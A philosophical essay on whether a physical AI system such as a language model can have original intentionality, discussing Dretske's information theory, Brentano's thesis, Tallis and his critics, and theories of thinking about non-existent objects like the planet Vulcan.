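# Whether a Physical AI System Can Have Genuine Intentionality

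## What it means for a state to be about something, and what it means to carry information

Intentionality is the property of a state, usually a mental state, by which it is about something. A belief that the bus is late is about the bus, and a wish for snow is about the weather. Most things lack this property. Dennett and Haugeland (1991) note in *Intentionality* that people have beliefs about icebergs, but an iceberg itself is not about anything. A thought can seemingly be about almost anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives the examples of dinosaurs, which are long dead, numbers, which may not exist in space and time, and Sherlock Holmes, whom a person can admire just as they can admire Einstein. Philosophers have argued since the 1870s over how a physical object such as a brain could have this property, and more recently over whether a machine could.

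The word "intentionality" comes from a Latin verb for aiming or pointing, and it has no special connection with doing things on purpose. An intention to catch the bus has intentionality because it is about catching the bus, but beliefs, fears and memories have it just as much.

"Intensional", spelled with an s, is a term from logic that describes sentences. A sentence is intensional if replacing a name in it with another name for the same thing can make a true sentence false. Hesperus and Phosphorus are both names for the planet Venus, so if "Hesperus is shining" is true, "Phosphorus is shining" is true too. But "Ava believes that Hesperus is shining" can be true while "Ava believes that Phosphorus is shining" is false, because Ava may think that the names belong to different planets. Reports of what people think are often intensional, which is why "intensional" and "intentional" appear together,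 but either term can apply without the other. Sentences about laws of nature are intensional, though laws of nature are not about anything. And if somebody saw the novelist Romain Gary, she saw Émile Ajar, whether or not she knew that Ajar was Gary's other name. So if seeing has intentionality, some reports of intentionality are not intensional. The logic of a sentence is therefore a poor test of whether the thing it describes is about something.

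"Belief" can mean either a state that a person is in at a particular time, presumably some condition of her brain, or the content of that state, such as that it will rain. Different states can have the same content, as when two people both expect rain, or one person both expects rain and dreads it. A state is in a person's head at the time she has it, even when its content concerns the Jurassic or next Tuesday. A belief is false when its content doesn't fit the world, so a person who wrongly expects rain is still in a real state.

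Road signs and printed words also have content, but they seem to get it from people. A red octagonal sign means that drivers must stop, but only because people have agreed that it does. Philosophers call this derived intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that a thought about stopping at a junction does not seem to need any such agreement, since people could think about how to get across a junction before any society had agreed on signs. If so, the thought has original intentionality, which does not depend on anyone's interpretation.

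David Papineau argues in *Teleosemantics* that there must be some original intentionality. Suppose every meaningful state got its meaning from being interpreted by means of other meaningful states. Those states would need interpreting in turn, and so on without end. The argument is good, but it leaves open where the regress stops and what stops it. Dennett, however, rejects any sharp line between original and derived intentionality, arguing that natural selection produced the intentionality of human minds.

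### Smoke, tree rings and a fuel gauge

Some things with no mind and no maker still seem to be about something else. Smoke over a forest means fire, and twelve rings in a stump mean that the tree lived for twelve years. Nobody arranged either connection, and both would hold even if there were no people.

In *Meaning*, the philosopher Grice (1957) offered a test that separates signs of this kind from words and signals. Nobody can sensibly say that a patient's spots mean measles but that he hasn't got measles. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, but a passenger can add that the conductor has made a mistake and it isn't full. Grice called the meaning of the spots natural and that of the bell nonnatural. Natural meaning guarantees the fact, at least under normal conditions (in a very bad year a tree may not grow a ring). Thoughts are like smoke in that nobody had to assign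 them a meaning, but they can be wrong, as the bell can.

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, turned the idea of a natural sign into a definition, which he had first published in a book of 1981. Let *r* be a signal, *s* the thing at the other end, and *k* whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities there. Then *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* exactly when

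$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad P(s \text{ is } F \mid k) < 1.$$

This means that the signal, together with what the receiver knows, makes it certain that *s* is *F*, while the receiver's knowledge alone does not.

Take a fuel gauge, which is Dretske's own example, and give it some numbers. Before looking at the dashboard, a driver has a 0.3 chance of finding the tank full. On 1,000 mornings, then, the tank is full on 300. Suppose that a reliable needle points to "full" on those 300 mornings and on no others. Given that reading, the probability of a full tank goes from 0.3 to 1, and the needle carries the information that the tank is full. Now suppose that the needle is sticky. It still points to "full" on all 300 mornings, but it also sticks there on about 33 of the other 700. The driver sees it at "full" on 333 mornings, and on 300 of them the tank really is full,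 which makes the probability 0.9. On Dretske's definition the sticky needle does not carry the information that the tank is full. It fails to carry it on every one of the 333 mornings, including the 300 on which the reading is correct. (It may still carry something weaker, such as the information that there is some fuel in the tank, if it never sticks at "full" over an empty one.)

The information a receiver gets also depends on *k*, what the receiver already knows. A driver who has just watched the tank being filled doesn't get the information that it is full from the needle, because for her the probability was already 1. A driver who knows that the tank is either full or empty gets the information that it is full from any reliable reading above "empty". Critics objected that a definition which mentions knowledge cannot help to explain knowledge. Dretske answered that one can remove *k*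 by applying the definition again to whatever the receiver knew beforehand. Scarantino writes in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* that he knows of nobody who has worked out this answer in detail.

A high probability is also not enough if it rests on coincidence. A thermometer that reads 72°F carries information about the room it hangs in, but not about a neighbour's room that happens to be just as warm, because it would have read the same had the neighbour's room been cold. Dretske therefore requires a lawful dependence between signal and source. This makes information selective in a way that recalls Ava and her planet. A compass needle carries information about the direction of the North Pole but not about the whereabouts of polar bears, even if the bears all live there, since no law keeps them there. Dretske took this to show that thermometers and voltmeters have a small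 degree of intentionality. The degree is very small because, when a law ties two properties together, any signal that carries information about one also carries information about the other, whereas a person can believe that a current is flowing between two points without believing anything about voltage.

### Why exactly 1?

Dretske gives three reasons for requiring certainty, strict as that requirement seems. First, if a probability of 0.9 were enough, a dashboard light could carry the information that the tank is full and the information that the battery is charged, each with a probability of 0.9, without carrying the information that both are true, because the probability of both might be only 0.81. Second, information could be lost in copying even though every link passed it on. Suppose that a camera reports the position of the sticky needle, and that a report of "full" is right about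 the needle nine times in ten. Each link reaches 0.9, but the report makes it only 0.81 probable that the tank is full. Third, a person who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, and Dretske sees no probability between 0.94 and 1 at which she would begin to know.

A sceptic will object that no real gauge reaches probability 1, since a spring can always break or a prankster interfere. Dretske replied that all talk of information takes some conditions as fixed, much as people call a refrigerator empty without counting the air in it. He called these "channel conditions" and admitted that deciding what counts as one is partly a practical matter. His reply works fairly well for a sound gauge, but not for a needle that sticks one morning in thirty, and many natural signals are more like that needle. In Scarantino's example, children on a street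 ring the doorbell and run away, so the bell no longer makes it certain that a visitor is at the door, and nobody can dismiss the children as a remote possibility. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book, also thought the demand for probability 1 was a mistake, though he didn't think it undermined Dretske's whole project.

Scarantino proposes a looser definition, on which a signal carries information about a condition when it raises or lowers the probability of that condition, relative to background data. He measures the change by the base-2 logarithm of the new probability divided by the old, so a signal that doubles a probability supplies one bit. The reliable needle supplies log₂(1/0.3), about 1.74 bits, in favour of a full tank, and the sticky one log₂(0.9/0.3), about 1.58. On this measure, the needle that failed Dretske's test is nearly as informative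 as the one that passed. The looser definition seems more useful for describing animals' alarm calls or nerve cells, since hardly anything in nature is perfectly reliable. But Dretske's reasons still count against saying that an imperfect signal carries the information *that* something is so.

### Information cannot be false, and beliefs can

On Dretske's definition, there is no false information, because a signal carries the information that a tank is full only if it guarantees that the tank is full. A fuel gauge whose needle is stuck on "full" over a half-empty tank therefore doesn't carry that information. It would be natural to say that the needle gives the driver false information, and Brandl notes in *Intentionality, Information, and Experience* that people talk about wrong or misleading information all the time. Dretske compares false information to a decoy duck, which is not a kind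 of duck. Brandl explains that Dretske's use of "information" follows words such as "know" and "remember", since nobody can know that the tank is full unless it is.

The driver looks at the stuck needle and believes that the tank is full. Her belief is false, but it is still about the tank, and it has the same content it would have had if the needle had been right. It misrepresents the tank, because it represents the tank as full when it is not. A state can misrepresent only if it keeps its content when that content is false. Information in Dretske's sense does not meet this condition, because a state carries the information that the tank is full only if the tank is full.

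The looser definition does not obviously help explain error. A needle at "full" raises the probability of a full tank to 0.9, even on mornings when the tank is half empty. A half-empty tank is improbable given that reading, but the improbability alone does not make the needle wrong. Calling it wrong requires a reason to single out "the tank is full" as what the reading is supposed to show, and with a real gauge that reason lies in the purposes of the people who built it. Philosophers who explain content by information therefore have to add something, most often a function that a state can fail to perform.

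### Language models, and the question in its two forms

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates how probable each possible next token is, where a token is a word or part of a word. It produces whole sentences by adding a token to the text and running again. The program does this calculation with a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple arithmetic and billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. The weights start out random and a training procedure adjusts them, so nobody chooses them by hand. The procedure runs the network on a passage, compares its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens, then usually train the model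 further on sample answers, people's ratings, and tasks whose results a computer can check.

A trained model's weights ordinarily stay fixed while it is in use, but its activation, the pattern of numbers inside the network as it processes an input, differs from one input to the next. A sentence about a full tank produces one pattern and a sentence about an empty tank produces another, and researchers with access to the model can record or change these patterns. An activation is a state in the sense used above, a physical condition of some computer chips at a certain moment, and it is the natural candidate for something in the machine that might be about a tank. The sentences a model prints are a less interesting case, since they have at least the derived intentionality of any English sentence that English speakers can read.

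Whether the activation has more than that depends on whether any physical thing can have original intentionality and, if so, whether an artificial thing can. Franz Brentano, who brought the topic into modern philosophy, held that nothing physical has it. Physicalists, who take everything to be physical or wholly fixed by the physical, cannot agree with him unless they also deny that people have beliefs, and few of them want to do that. Most of them think a person is a physical thing with original intentionality, and they try to explain how. If Brentano was right, no wholly physical machine can have original intentionality. But even if people are physical things that have it, a computer might not, because human aboutness might depend on consciousness or on being alive, and a computer might have neither.

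## The argument that physical states cannot reach future, possible or non-existent things

In *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874), Brentano wrote that every mental phenomenon contains something within itself as its object. Someone who judges affirms or denies something, and someone who loves or hates has an object of that love or hate. He found nothing similar in physical phenomena, and he proposed to define mental phenomena by this feature, which he called the "intentional inexistence" of an object. Modern readers can easily misunderstand the phrase, which Brentano took from medieval philosophy. Moran explains in *Brentano's Thesis* (1996) that "inexistence" meant existing in something, not failing to exist.

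The objects of thought often do not exist. When Brentano reissued part of the book in 1911, he discussed this in remarks that appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If one thing is larger than another, or one event causes another, both must exist. But if someone thinks of something, only the thinker has to exist. Some thoughts are true only if their object doesn't exist, such as the thought that there are no ghosts. Brentano began to doubt that thinking was a relation at all. If his doubt was justified, it undermines the argument below.

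Moran thinks many philosophers are mistaken to credit Brentano with showing that materialism is false, and traces the mistake to what the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm wrote in the 1950s. Brentano used "physical phenomena" to mean things like colours as they appear in experience, not brains or tables. In 1874 he assumed that mental states depended on physical ones, and he only later became a full dualist, holding that mind and matter are distinct.

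The modern problem is real, whoever first thought of it. Moran quotes a well-known statement of it by the philosopher Hartry Field. Believing and desiring appear to relate people to propositions, which are what clauses such as "that the bus is late" express. Field wrote that a materialist who accepts this appearance must show that the relation is not irreducibly mental. His version of the problem also applies to thoughts about present things, such as a belief about a bus in plain view, because most philosophers who believe in propositions think that propositions have no location and cause nothing.

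### The argument in steps

Field asked for an explanation of how a physical thing could have beliefs. The argument against machines is meant to show that no such explanation is possible for a large class of thoughts.

1. If a physical state is about a thing, that is only because of physical relations between the state and that thing.
2. Physical relations hold only between things that exist, and a cause comes before its effect.
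3. Human thoughts are about future things, merely possible things and things that do not exist.
4. So human thoughts have an aboutness that no physical state has.
5. An AI system is wholly physical, so it lacks that aboutness.

Premise 1 is natural if we start from examples like fuel gauges. If the needle is about the tank at all, that seems to be because the fuel in the tank moves the needle. (People can also interpret the needle, but then its intentionality is only derived.) The words "that thing" are important because the argument would fail if relations to other things, such as horses and horns, could make a state be about a unicorn.

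The argument becomes stronger when we compare the same thought in two different futures. On Monday Ava expects rain on Tuesday. Her expectation has the same content whether or not it rains. But her state can be related to Tuesday's rain only if it rains on Tuesday, so that relation cannot be what gives her expectation its content.

The same reasoning applies to more ordinary thoughts. Ava believes that there is milk in the fridge, and she would have the same belief if her brother had just finished it. If premise 1 is true, a physical state could be about the milk in the fridge only while there was some, so it could never be the false belief that there is milk there. The first two premises therefore create a problem for any state that can be wrong about whether something is there, not just for novels and daydreams.

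### Three kinds of absent object

Tuesday's rain, if it comes, will be as physical as Monday's, and Ava's thought stands in some physical relations to it, such as happening a day earlier and two miles away. Those relations are not enough to make the thought about the rain, since Monday's traffic stands in them too and isn't about the rain. Premise 2 excludes a more useful relation, in which the thing causes the thought. Sometimes the thought causes the thing instead, as when a plan to paint a door green leads to a green door, but no thought about tomorrow's sunrise affects the sun. One cause may also produce both, as when low pressure on Monday leads to Ava's expectation and to the rain. Whether that would make her state about the rain depends on one's view of information about the future. The obstacle for future things is therefore the direction of causation, and it is larger if, as some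 philosophers think, the future does not exist.

A bridge that an engineer designs but nobody builds is a harder case, because it never exists and so is neither a cause nor an effect of anything. The engineer's thoughts are physically related to her drawings and to other bridges she has seen, but she is thinking about the unbuilt one. The philosopher David Lewis held that merely possible things exist in other worlds as concrete as our own. This would give the engineer's thought an object, but not a physical relation to it, because on Lewis's view nothing in one world causes anything in another.

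A reader's thought about Sherlock Holmes has many causes, including a printed copy of the story, the manuscript and Arthur Conan Doyle, but none of them is a detective in Baker Street. Other non-existent things, such as round squares, could not have existed under any circumstances, yet people can think about them well enough to see that there are none. Brentano's remark about denial has the most force here, because the thought that there are no round squares is true precisely because the thing it is supposedly related to does not exist.

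Dinosaurs don't raise this difficulty, even though they are also absent, because they left bones, and a chain of causes runs from a living dinosaur to a museum visitor's thoughts. Future, possible and non-existent things present different obstacles, so an answer that works for one kind may not work for another. Low pressure today might link a thought to rain next Tuesday, but nothing similar links a thought to a round square.

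### Tallis on the gaze, the puddle and the possible

In *About Aboutness*, a 2019 magazine column, Raymond Tallis finds the difficulty even in seeing a cup. Tallis, a philosopher who spent much of his career as a doctor and neuroscientist, doesn't dispute that light bounces off the cup, enters the eyes and sets off activity that ends in the visual cortex. He writes that this explains how the light gets in, but hardly how the gaze looks out. The causes run from the cup to the person, while her experience points from her to the cup. Even if brain activity did somehow point back along the chain of its own causes, we would still need to explain why it pointed at the cup rather than at the retina, which is nearer, or at the lamp, which is further back.

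The outward gaze is a metaphor, since nothing leaves the eye, and a physicalist may fairly ask what needs explaining. The question about the retina is much more precise. Anyone who explains aboutness in terms of causes has to answer it, because a causal chain has many links and the experience is about only one of them.

Tallis also considers philosophers who identify aboutness with a correlation between states of the brain and states of the environment. He objects that correlation is everywhere. The surface of a puddle tracks the clouds above it, but he argues that where there is no conscious being, what happens on the water is not an image of a cloud, let alone an image about one. This is a good objection to the view that correlation is enough, but a weaker one to the view that a state must also do something for the system it belongs to. A puddle makes no use of its reflection, whereas an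 animal uses what it sees to find food and avoid falls. Tallis also introduces the idea that aboutness depends on consciousness when he specifies that no conscious being is present, and the puddle example does not show that this is true.

Tallis approaches possible and non-existent things through language. By the age of one, a child constantly points at things she wants her parents to see. Following the psychologist Michael Tomasello, Tallis thinks this shared attention is the key to what makes human minds distinctive. People who share a language can then tell stories about things that don't exist and describe a common future. In this way they bring possibility into "a material world that has no option but actuality".

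Tallis later built a defence of free will on this idea, in a book that was the subject of a 2022 symposium in the journal *Human Affairs*. *Freedom. An Impossible Reality*, his reply to the other contributors, gives the example of a trip to London to argue for better care of stroke patients. A meeting guides the trip, though it hasn't happened yet and he can envisage it only in outline. He thinks that material events, by contrast, are complete in every detail and don't reach beyond the present, and that a brain at a given time is therefore confined to that time.

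This contrast seems to prove less than Tallis thinks. The diary entry "meeting, London, Thursday" is a patch of ink that exists today and has an exact shape, but the meeting it represents is in the future, and the entry leaves out nearly everything about it. The ink has only derived intentionality, so the example doesn't show that a brain could do the same unaided. But it does show that something present and exact in every detail can represent something that is in the future and only loosely specified.

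### The replies to Tallis

In his symposium reply, *Jail Break*, Thomas Clark (2022) argues that thinking about possibilities is a kind of simulation. A person who imagines two ways of spending Thursday is at a "virtual distance" from the world, but not from her own neurons. The contents of her thoughts "supervene" on her brain, meaning that she could not have imagined anything different unless her brain had been physically different. Clark also accuses Tallis of arguing from ignorance, since the fact that nobody has yet explained intentionality in physical terms doesn't show that nobody can.

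Tallis replied that nobody has even the idea of such an explanation, and that this is reasonable grounds for placing intentional consciousness outside nature as science describes it. He added that if thoughts were electrical discharges, it would be hard to see how they could include the thought that they were electrical discharges. Here he assumes what he has to prove, because physicalists hold that some electrical discharges in the brain are about electrical discharges.

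Tallis has a stronger argument when he draws support for his view from a concession by Clark. Clark allows that neurons alone probably can't explain aboutness, since it involves a person's past and present dealings with the world. If so, the state of a person's brain at one moment doesn't determine what that person is thinking about, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that content supervenes on the brain. But the dealings Clark has in mind, such as having met a certain person or visited a certain city, are physical events too, so a physicalist can count them among the facts that determine content.

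According to Tallis's report of her paper, Helen Steward made a briefer objection that seems more damaging. She argued that even if possibilities are not part of nature, the capacity to imagine them may be a natural property of complex organisms. Tallis had inferred that because an *object* of thought is not in the physical world, the *thinking* is not wholly in it either, and Steward saw no need for that inference. Tallis answers that humans, unlike other animals, entertain possibilities explicitly, discuss them and put them in calendars. He cites Wittgenstein's remark that we say a dog is afraid his master may beat him, but not that he is afraid his master may beat him tomorrow. Crows and jays hide food and come back for it later, but Tallis notes that their apparent planning is tied to feeding. He may be right about all these animals, but that would show only that human planning is unusual,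 not that it is non-physical.

Other contributors questioned the gap that Tallis sees between thinkers and the rest of nature. Adam Rostowski compared a person's relation to a cup with a bacterium's one-sided relation to the oxygen it needs, but Tallis was not persuaded that the two were even distantly related. Jan Halák argued that human agency grows from the world rather than entering it from outside. Tallis agreed that it begins that way, but maintained that people increasingly come to act on nature from outside. James Tartaglia thought the whole position looked like dualism, which Tallis denied because he holds that consciousness is not a kind of stuff. Tallis calls himself an agnostic about what kinds of thing ultimately exist, though he rejects materialism, dualism and panpsychism (the view that all matter has some mental aspect). His position has so little positive content that it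 is hard to know what would follow from it for machines. He does say that no artificial system is conscious, but he states this as a fact rather than deriving it from his argument.

### The argument applies to brains too

The five-step argument applies to brains as well as to silicon, since both are physical. Tuesday's rain does not cause what Ava's brain does on Monday. If the first two premises are true, no state of her brain is about Tuesday's rain, and she can think about the rain only if her thinking is not wholly physical. Tallis accepts this conclusion. He holds that a reasonably intact brain is necessary for conscious agency, but that the brain's workings are not sufficient to explain it.

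A physicalist therefore can't use the argument against machines. If people are wholly physical and make plans for Tuesday, at least one of the first two premises is false, so the argument fails. The same applies to anyone who thinks brains have a special power that computers lack. John Searle, for instance, grants intentionality to brains, so his case against computers has to rest on other grounds.

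The few physicalists who deny that people have beliefs and desires are called eliminative materialists. They could accept the first two premises and reject the third, since on their view nobody really has beliefs about next Tuesday. But then people are no better off than machines. (As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, eliminative materialists also have to explain how there come to be man-made objects, such as corkscrews, which seem to exist only because somebody wanted to open bottles.)

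Rejecting physicalism does not by itself separate people from machines either. Suppose human thought has a non-physical side that somehow accompanies a working brain. The brain is made of ordinary atoms, and nobody could have predicted this non-physical side by examining them, so a sufficiently complicated computer might have one too. The last step of the argument requires an AI system to be *wholly* physical, and examining its chips doesn't establish this any more than examining neurons does for people. Anyone who wants to keep the conclusion about machines needs an independent reason to think that the non-physical side accompanies brains but not computers.

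### Two arguments that do not depend on absent objects

Beliefs, wishes, fears and all other intentional states have intentionality in common. George Bealer argues in *Materialism and the Logical Structure of Intentionality* that if nobody could ever say what intentionality is without using words such as "belief" or "represent", it would not be a physical property, and so the states that share it would not be purely physical. Bealer thinks this would be true even if every particular kind of mental state had a complete physical analysis of its own. A materialist might try to join the separate analyses with the word "or", but one of Bealer's objections is that nobody could write out the result unless the number of possible kinds of intentional state were finite.

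Bealer thinks that a general analysis is possible, and he looks for it in logic. His main example is his belief that he has two shoes on. He might not have had this belief, and he could have it even if it were false. He could also have it without believing that the number of shoes he has on is the seventh root of 128, even though that root is 2 and so the two beliefs must be either both true or both false. According to Bealer, all basic intentional states involve, directly or indirectly, natural relations with these features, where "natural" excludes relations that philosophers contrive as counterexamples. He then argues that any satisfactory analysis will bring in a level of organization that is not physical. So on his view materialism fails whether or not there is an analysis.

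The argument's weak point is the step from saying that a state has no physical analysis to saying that it isn't physical. Nobody can say in physical terms what all chairs have in common, yet chairs are physical. If two worlds matched in every physical detail, including what people did in them, they would contain the same chairs, whether or not anyone could define "chair". A physicalist can say the same about beliefs. Bealer more or less allows for this in a footnote, where he explains that he means materialism in its traditional sense and that some philosophers who now call themselves materialists might accept his views.

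Richard Johns (2013), in *Why physicalism seems to be (and is) incompatible with intentionality*, tries to derive a contradiction from the idea of a thinking machine. He assumes a machine about as intelligent as a clever human, whose physical state at any moment fixes what it is thinking. A being with unlimited powers of calculation could then work out the machine's thought from a physical description of the machine. When the machine is thinking that something has a certain physical property, Johns calls its state "inclusive" if the state itself has that property. For example, the state is inclusive if the machine is thinking that logic gate 76,352 is off in at least one state, and that gate is off at the time.

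Johns argues that being inclusive is a physical property, because the calculating being could work out from the physical description which property the machine was thinking about, and then check whether the state had it. A machine as clever as a human could understand the definition of "inclusive", so it could think that some states are non-inclusive. If its state while thinking this is inclusive, the state has the property the thought is about, so it is non-inclusive. If the state is non-inclusive, it has that property, so it is inclusive. Both cases are contradictory, and Johns concludes that no such machine can exist.

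An old puzzle about the word "heterological" has the same form. A word is heterological if it doesn't describe itself. ("Long" is heterological, because it is a short word.) The word "heterological" seems to be heterological if and only if it isn't. Johns accepts the usual solution, that the definition doesn't extend to the word itself. He thinks this solution doesn't apply to his own definition, because he limited it to physical properties and because, if physicalism is true, a physical description always settles whether a state is inclusive.

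This reply rests on Johns's assumption that the machine's physical state alone fixes what it is thinking. Many physicalists reject this assumption because they believe, as Clark does, that content also depends on surroundings and history. Bealer would accept at least part of it, since he holds that an exact physical double of himself that came into being by coincidence, with no history, could be aware that it was in pain. Johns could avoid this disagreement by counting the surroundings and history as part of the state. He would still need the machine to have a thought with exactly the content he describes, and his only ground for this is that a human can follow the definition. A physicalist can reply that humans and machines can both follow the definition, but that it gives no settled content to a thought about the state one is in while thinking it. Johns himself believes much the same about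 "heterological".

Critics might also say that the argument proves too much, because it seems to show that not even God could fully understand a mind. Johns accepts something close to this. He suggests a mind is a concrete thing with an aspect that no mathematical description captures and no mind can fully grasp. But he thinks concrete things in general have such an aspect, because a mathematical description of a process is the same whether or not the process ever happens. A computer is a concrete thing too, so his suggestion gives no reason to think that a brain could have thoughts and a computer could not.

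## Whether thinking of something is a relation to it

In 1846 astronomers found the planet Neptune close to where the French mathematician Urbain Le Verrier had calculated it would be, based on irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In 1859 he tried the same method on Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun shifts a little more each century than Newton's theory allows, and suggested that an unseen planet nearer the Sun was pulling on it. Astronomers called the planet Vulcan and searched for it for decades, and some thought they had seen it, but it does not exist. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the shift without an extra planet.

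The argument against physical aboutness depends on the assumption that a physical state can be about a thing only through relations to that thing. Le Verrier's planets, Neptune and Vulcan, are a good test of this assumption because he thought about both in much the same way, but only Neptune existed for him to be related to.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

Marchesi (2021), in *A Radical Relationist Solution to the Problem of Intentional Inexistence*, sets out the difficulty as a conflict between three claims, each of which seems true by itself:

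- Thinking of something is a relation between the thinker and that thing.
- A relation holds only between things that exist.
- People sometimes think of things that do not exist.

Le Verrier thought of Vulcan, a planet that never existed. If his thinking of Vulcan was a relation to it, and relations hold only between things that exist, then Vulcan existed. So at least one of those two claims is false.

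Marchesi finds an early form of the puzzle in Plato's *Theaetetus*, where Socrates argues that a person who has an opinion about what is not has no opinion at all. On this view, people never think of things that do not exist. Le Verrier believed in the planet Vulcan for eighteen years, until he died in 1877, and the view implies that he only seemed to be thinking about something. *Is Intentionality a Relation?* (Bourget and Mendelovici 2023), a dialogue between defenders of three rival views, gives two reasons to reject this. People can tell that their minds are not empty when they think of Santa Claus, and thoughts about different non-existent things differ from one another. An astronomer looking for Vulcan pointed a telescope near the Sun, while a chemist looking for phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly gave off, heated metals. If neither was thinking of anything, it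 is hard to explain why they did such different things.

One might still argue that a thought's object must cause the thought, and that only existing things cause anything. Marchesi accepts that causes must exist but denies that a thought's object has to cause it. If a malicious God planted in someone's mind a thought about her laptop, God would be the cause and the laptop the object. In a real case, the Sun's gravity, which doesn't behave quite as Newton said, caused Le Verrier's thoughts about Vulcan, but those thoughts were not about the Sun's gravity.

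One compromise is that Le Verrier's thoughts about Neptune related him to Neptune, while his thoughts about Vulcan were states of some other kind. One of Bourget and Mendelovici's characters objects that nothing supports this except the wish to save a theory, since the two sorts of thought feel alike and play the same part in reasoning. The objection is not conclusive, because a genuine banknote and a perfect forgery also look alike and buy the same things, yet one is genuine because of where it came from. But anyone who accepts the compromise still has to explain the thoughts about Vulcan, and that explanation would probably also cover most of what Le Verrier thought about Neptune before anyone had seen it.

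### Accepting objects that do not exist

Alexius Meinong, an Austrian philosopher who had studied under Brentano, held that a thing can have properties without existing. His student Ernst Mally, whom Marchesi quotes, gave the example of an omniscient man, who is omniscient even if he does not exist. Likewise, Vulcan would be a planet inside Mercury's orbit, and it would also have the property of being what Le Verrier thought about. Marchesi defends a view of this type, on which all thinking is a relation to what one thinks of, and some relations are to things that do not exist.

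In *Brentano's Mature Theory of Intentionality*, Kriegel (2016) finds it absurd that a relation could hold with one of its terms missing. He compares this to a mass of two kilograms without an object that has it. Philosophers on his side often point out that if one person hits another, both must exist. The logician Graham Priest, whom Marchesi quotes, replies that it is a staggering mistake to generalize from one example to all relations. Priest is right about that, but Kriegel's comparison with mass doesn't depend on such a generalization.

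Colin McGinn defends a recent version of Meinong's approach in *The Objects of Intentionality*. He holds that people can refer to things that do not exist in any sense, whereas some of Meinong's followers give such things a weaker kind of being. On his account, Vulcan is a planet with everything a planet has except existence, rather than an idea in anyone's mind or the meaning of a word. It has only the properties that people represent it as having, so it has no definite number of craters, and people could not turn out to be wrong about most of its features.

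McGinn even thinks that people who see or think of existing things are also thinking of non-existent ones. Suppose a woman is looking at a dog called Fido. Someone removes Fido but keeps her experience going with electrodes in her brain, so she seems to see a dog that isn't there. McGinn calls this non-existent dog Rex. If Fido comes back, her experience doesn't change, and McGinn thinks it would be odd if Fido's return got rid of Rex. He concludes that Rex was an object of her experience throughout. But this assumes that a hallucination has an object that one can name and keep track of. Someone who thinks the woman merely had an experience like that of seeing a dog need not accept that Rex was ever an object of it.

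Crane (2001), in *Intentional objects*, asks what would make it true that two people were thinking of the same non-existent object. Astronomers disagreed about how far Vulcan was from the Sun, and it isn't clear whether they were looking for one missing planet or several. Crane also doubts that anyone can make sense of an indeterminate object, such as a man with no particular height or hair colour. McGinn can answer that the gaps in such objects are only gaps in what people have imagined. Vulcan's effects are harder for him to explain. He says that Sherlock Holmes has causal powers because the stories give him some. By the same reasoning, Vulcan pulls on Mercury because astronomers represented it as doing so, but Mercury is a real planet and no such planet pulls on it.

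### Replacing the name with a description

Bertrand Russell, in 1905, proposed a way of talking about what does not exist without referring to it. Many apparent names, he thought, are really descriptions in disguise. "Vulcan" might be short for "the planet inside Mercury's orbit that causes the extra shift". If *Vx* means that *x* is such a planet, "Vulcan does not exist" becomes

$$\neg\exists x\,\bigl(Vx \land \forall y\,(Vy \rightarrow y = x)\bigr).$$

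This means that it is not the case that exactly one thing is such a planet. The formula contains no name for Vulcan. It is about the things that exist, and it is true because none of them fits the description. Likewise, "Pegasus does not exist" means that nothing is the winged horse of the myth.

"Le Verrier hoped to find Vulcan" now has two readings. It could mean that there is exactly one such planet and Le Verrier hoped to find it, which is false. Or it could mean that Le Verrier hoped that there was exactly one such planet and that he would find it, which is true. On the true reading, his hope involves the properties of being a planet, orbiting the Sun and pulling on Mercury, all of which other planets have. He didn't need any relation to Vulcan itself. The same analysis applies to his thoughts about Neptune before anyone had seen it, so Russell doesn't have to treat the two planets differently.

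The analysis suits Vulcan well because Le Verrier had only a description to go on, but it suits many other names less well. Bourget and Mendelovici note that most philosophers now reject the description theory of names, largely because of Saul Kripke's criticisms. A schoolgirl who remembers only that Vulcan was a planet that turned out not to exist can still wonder what it was supposed to be like, though her description also fits other planets that astronomers once proposed. She may be relying on her teacher's better description, but then what she is thinking of depends on more than the description in her own mind.

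### Relating the thinker to a content

On Russell's analysis, Le Verrier is not related to Vulcan, but he still seems to be related to what he believed. On what Bourget and Mendelovici call the Abstract Contents View, what he believed is a proposition or some other abstract thing, outside space and time. The proposition that there is a planet inside Mercury's orbit exists even though it is false, so the thinker always has something to be related to. The view keeps the claims that a relation can hold only between things that exist and that people can think of Vulcan, and gives up only the claim that thinking of Vulcan relates them to it.

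On this view, Le Verrier wanted it to be true that there was a planet, and that would have required a real one. Wanting a proposition to be true is different from wanting the proposition, so the view doesn't imply that he was looking for a proposition. The same distinction answers a character in the dialogue who complains that a man who wants a beer doesn't want anything abstract.

A more serious problem is that some contents may involve properties that nothing has. Bourget and Mendelovici's example is the redness that a ripe tomato appears to have. Some philosophers think that surfaces only reflect light in certain ways, and that nothing is red in the way things look red. If this redness is also simple, we can't explain thoughts about it as combinations of properties that things do have. The thinker would then have to be related to a property that exists apart from anything in the concrete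 world. A defender can answer that explaining thought justifies accepting such properties, if the view does explain it.

It is doubtful that being related to a thing is enough to bring it to mind. Being taller than someone does not bring him to mind, and neither does living on the same planet. Bourget and Mendelovici ask how any relation to an independent thing could do so, and the question is harder if the thing is abstract, with no location and apparently no effects. Their defender of abstract contents replies that, on one old view, a tomato is round because of its relation to the abstract property of roundness. If that relation makes a difference to the concrete world, the relation involved in thinking might too. The opponent finds this latter relation mysterious.

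A physicalist could take a more modest view of propositions. We use the number three to say how heavy a three-kilogram parcel is, though the number has no effect on the parcel. Propositions might likewise be labels that people use to classify brain states. This removes the worry about how an abstract thing could affect a thinker, but most of the problem remains. We can explain why a parcel gets the number three by describing how scales work, but the physicalist has yet to explain why a brain state gets the label "there is a planet inside Mercury's orbit".

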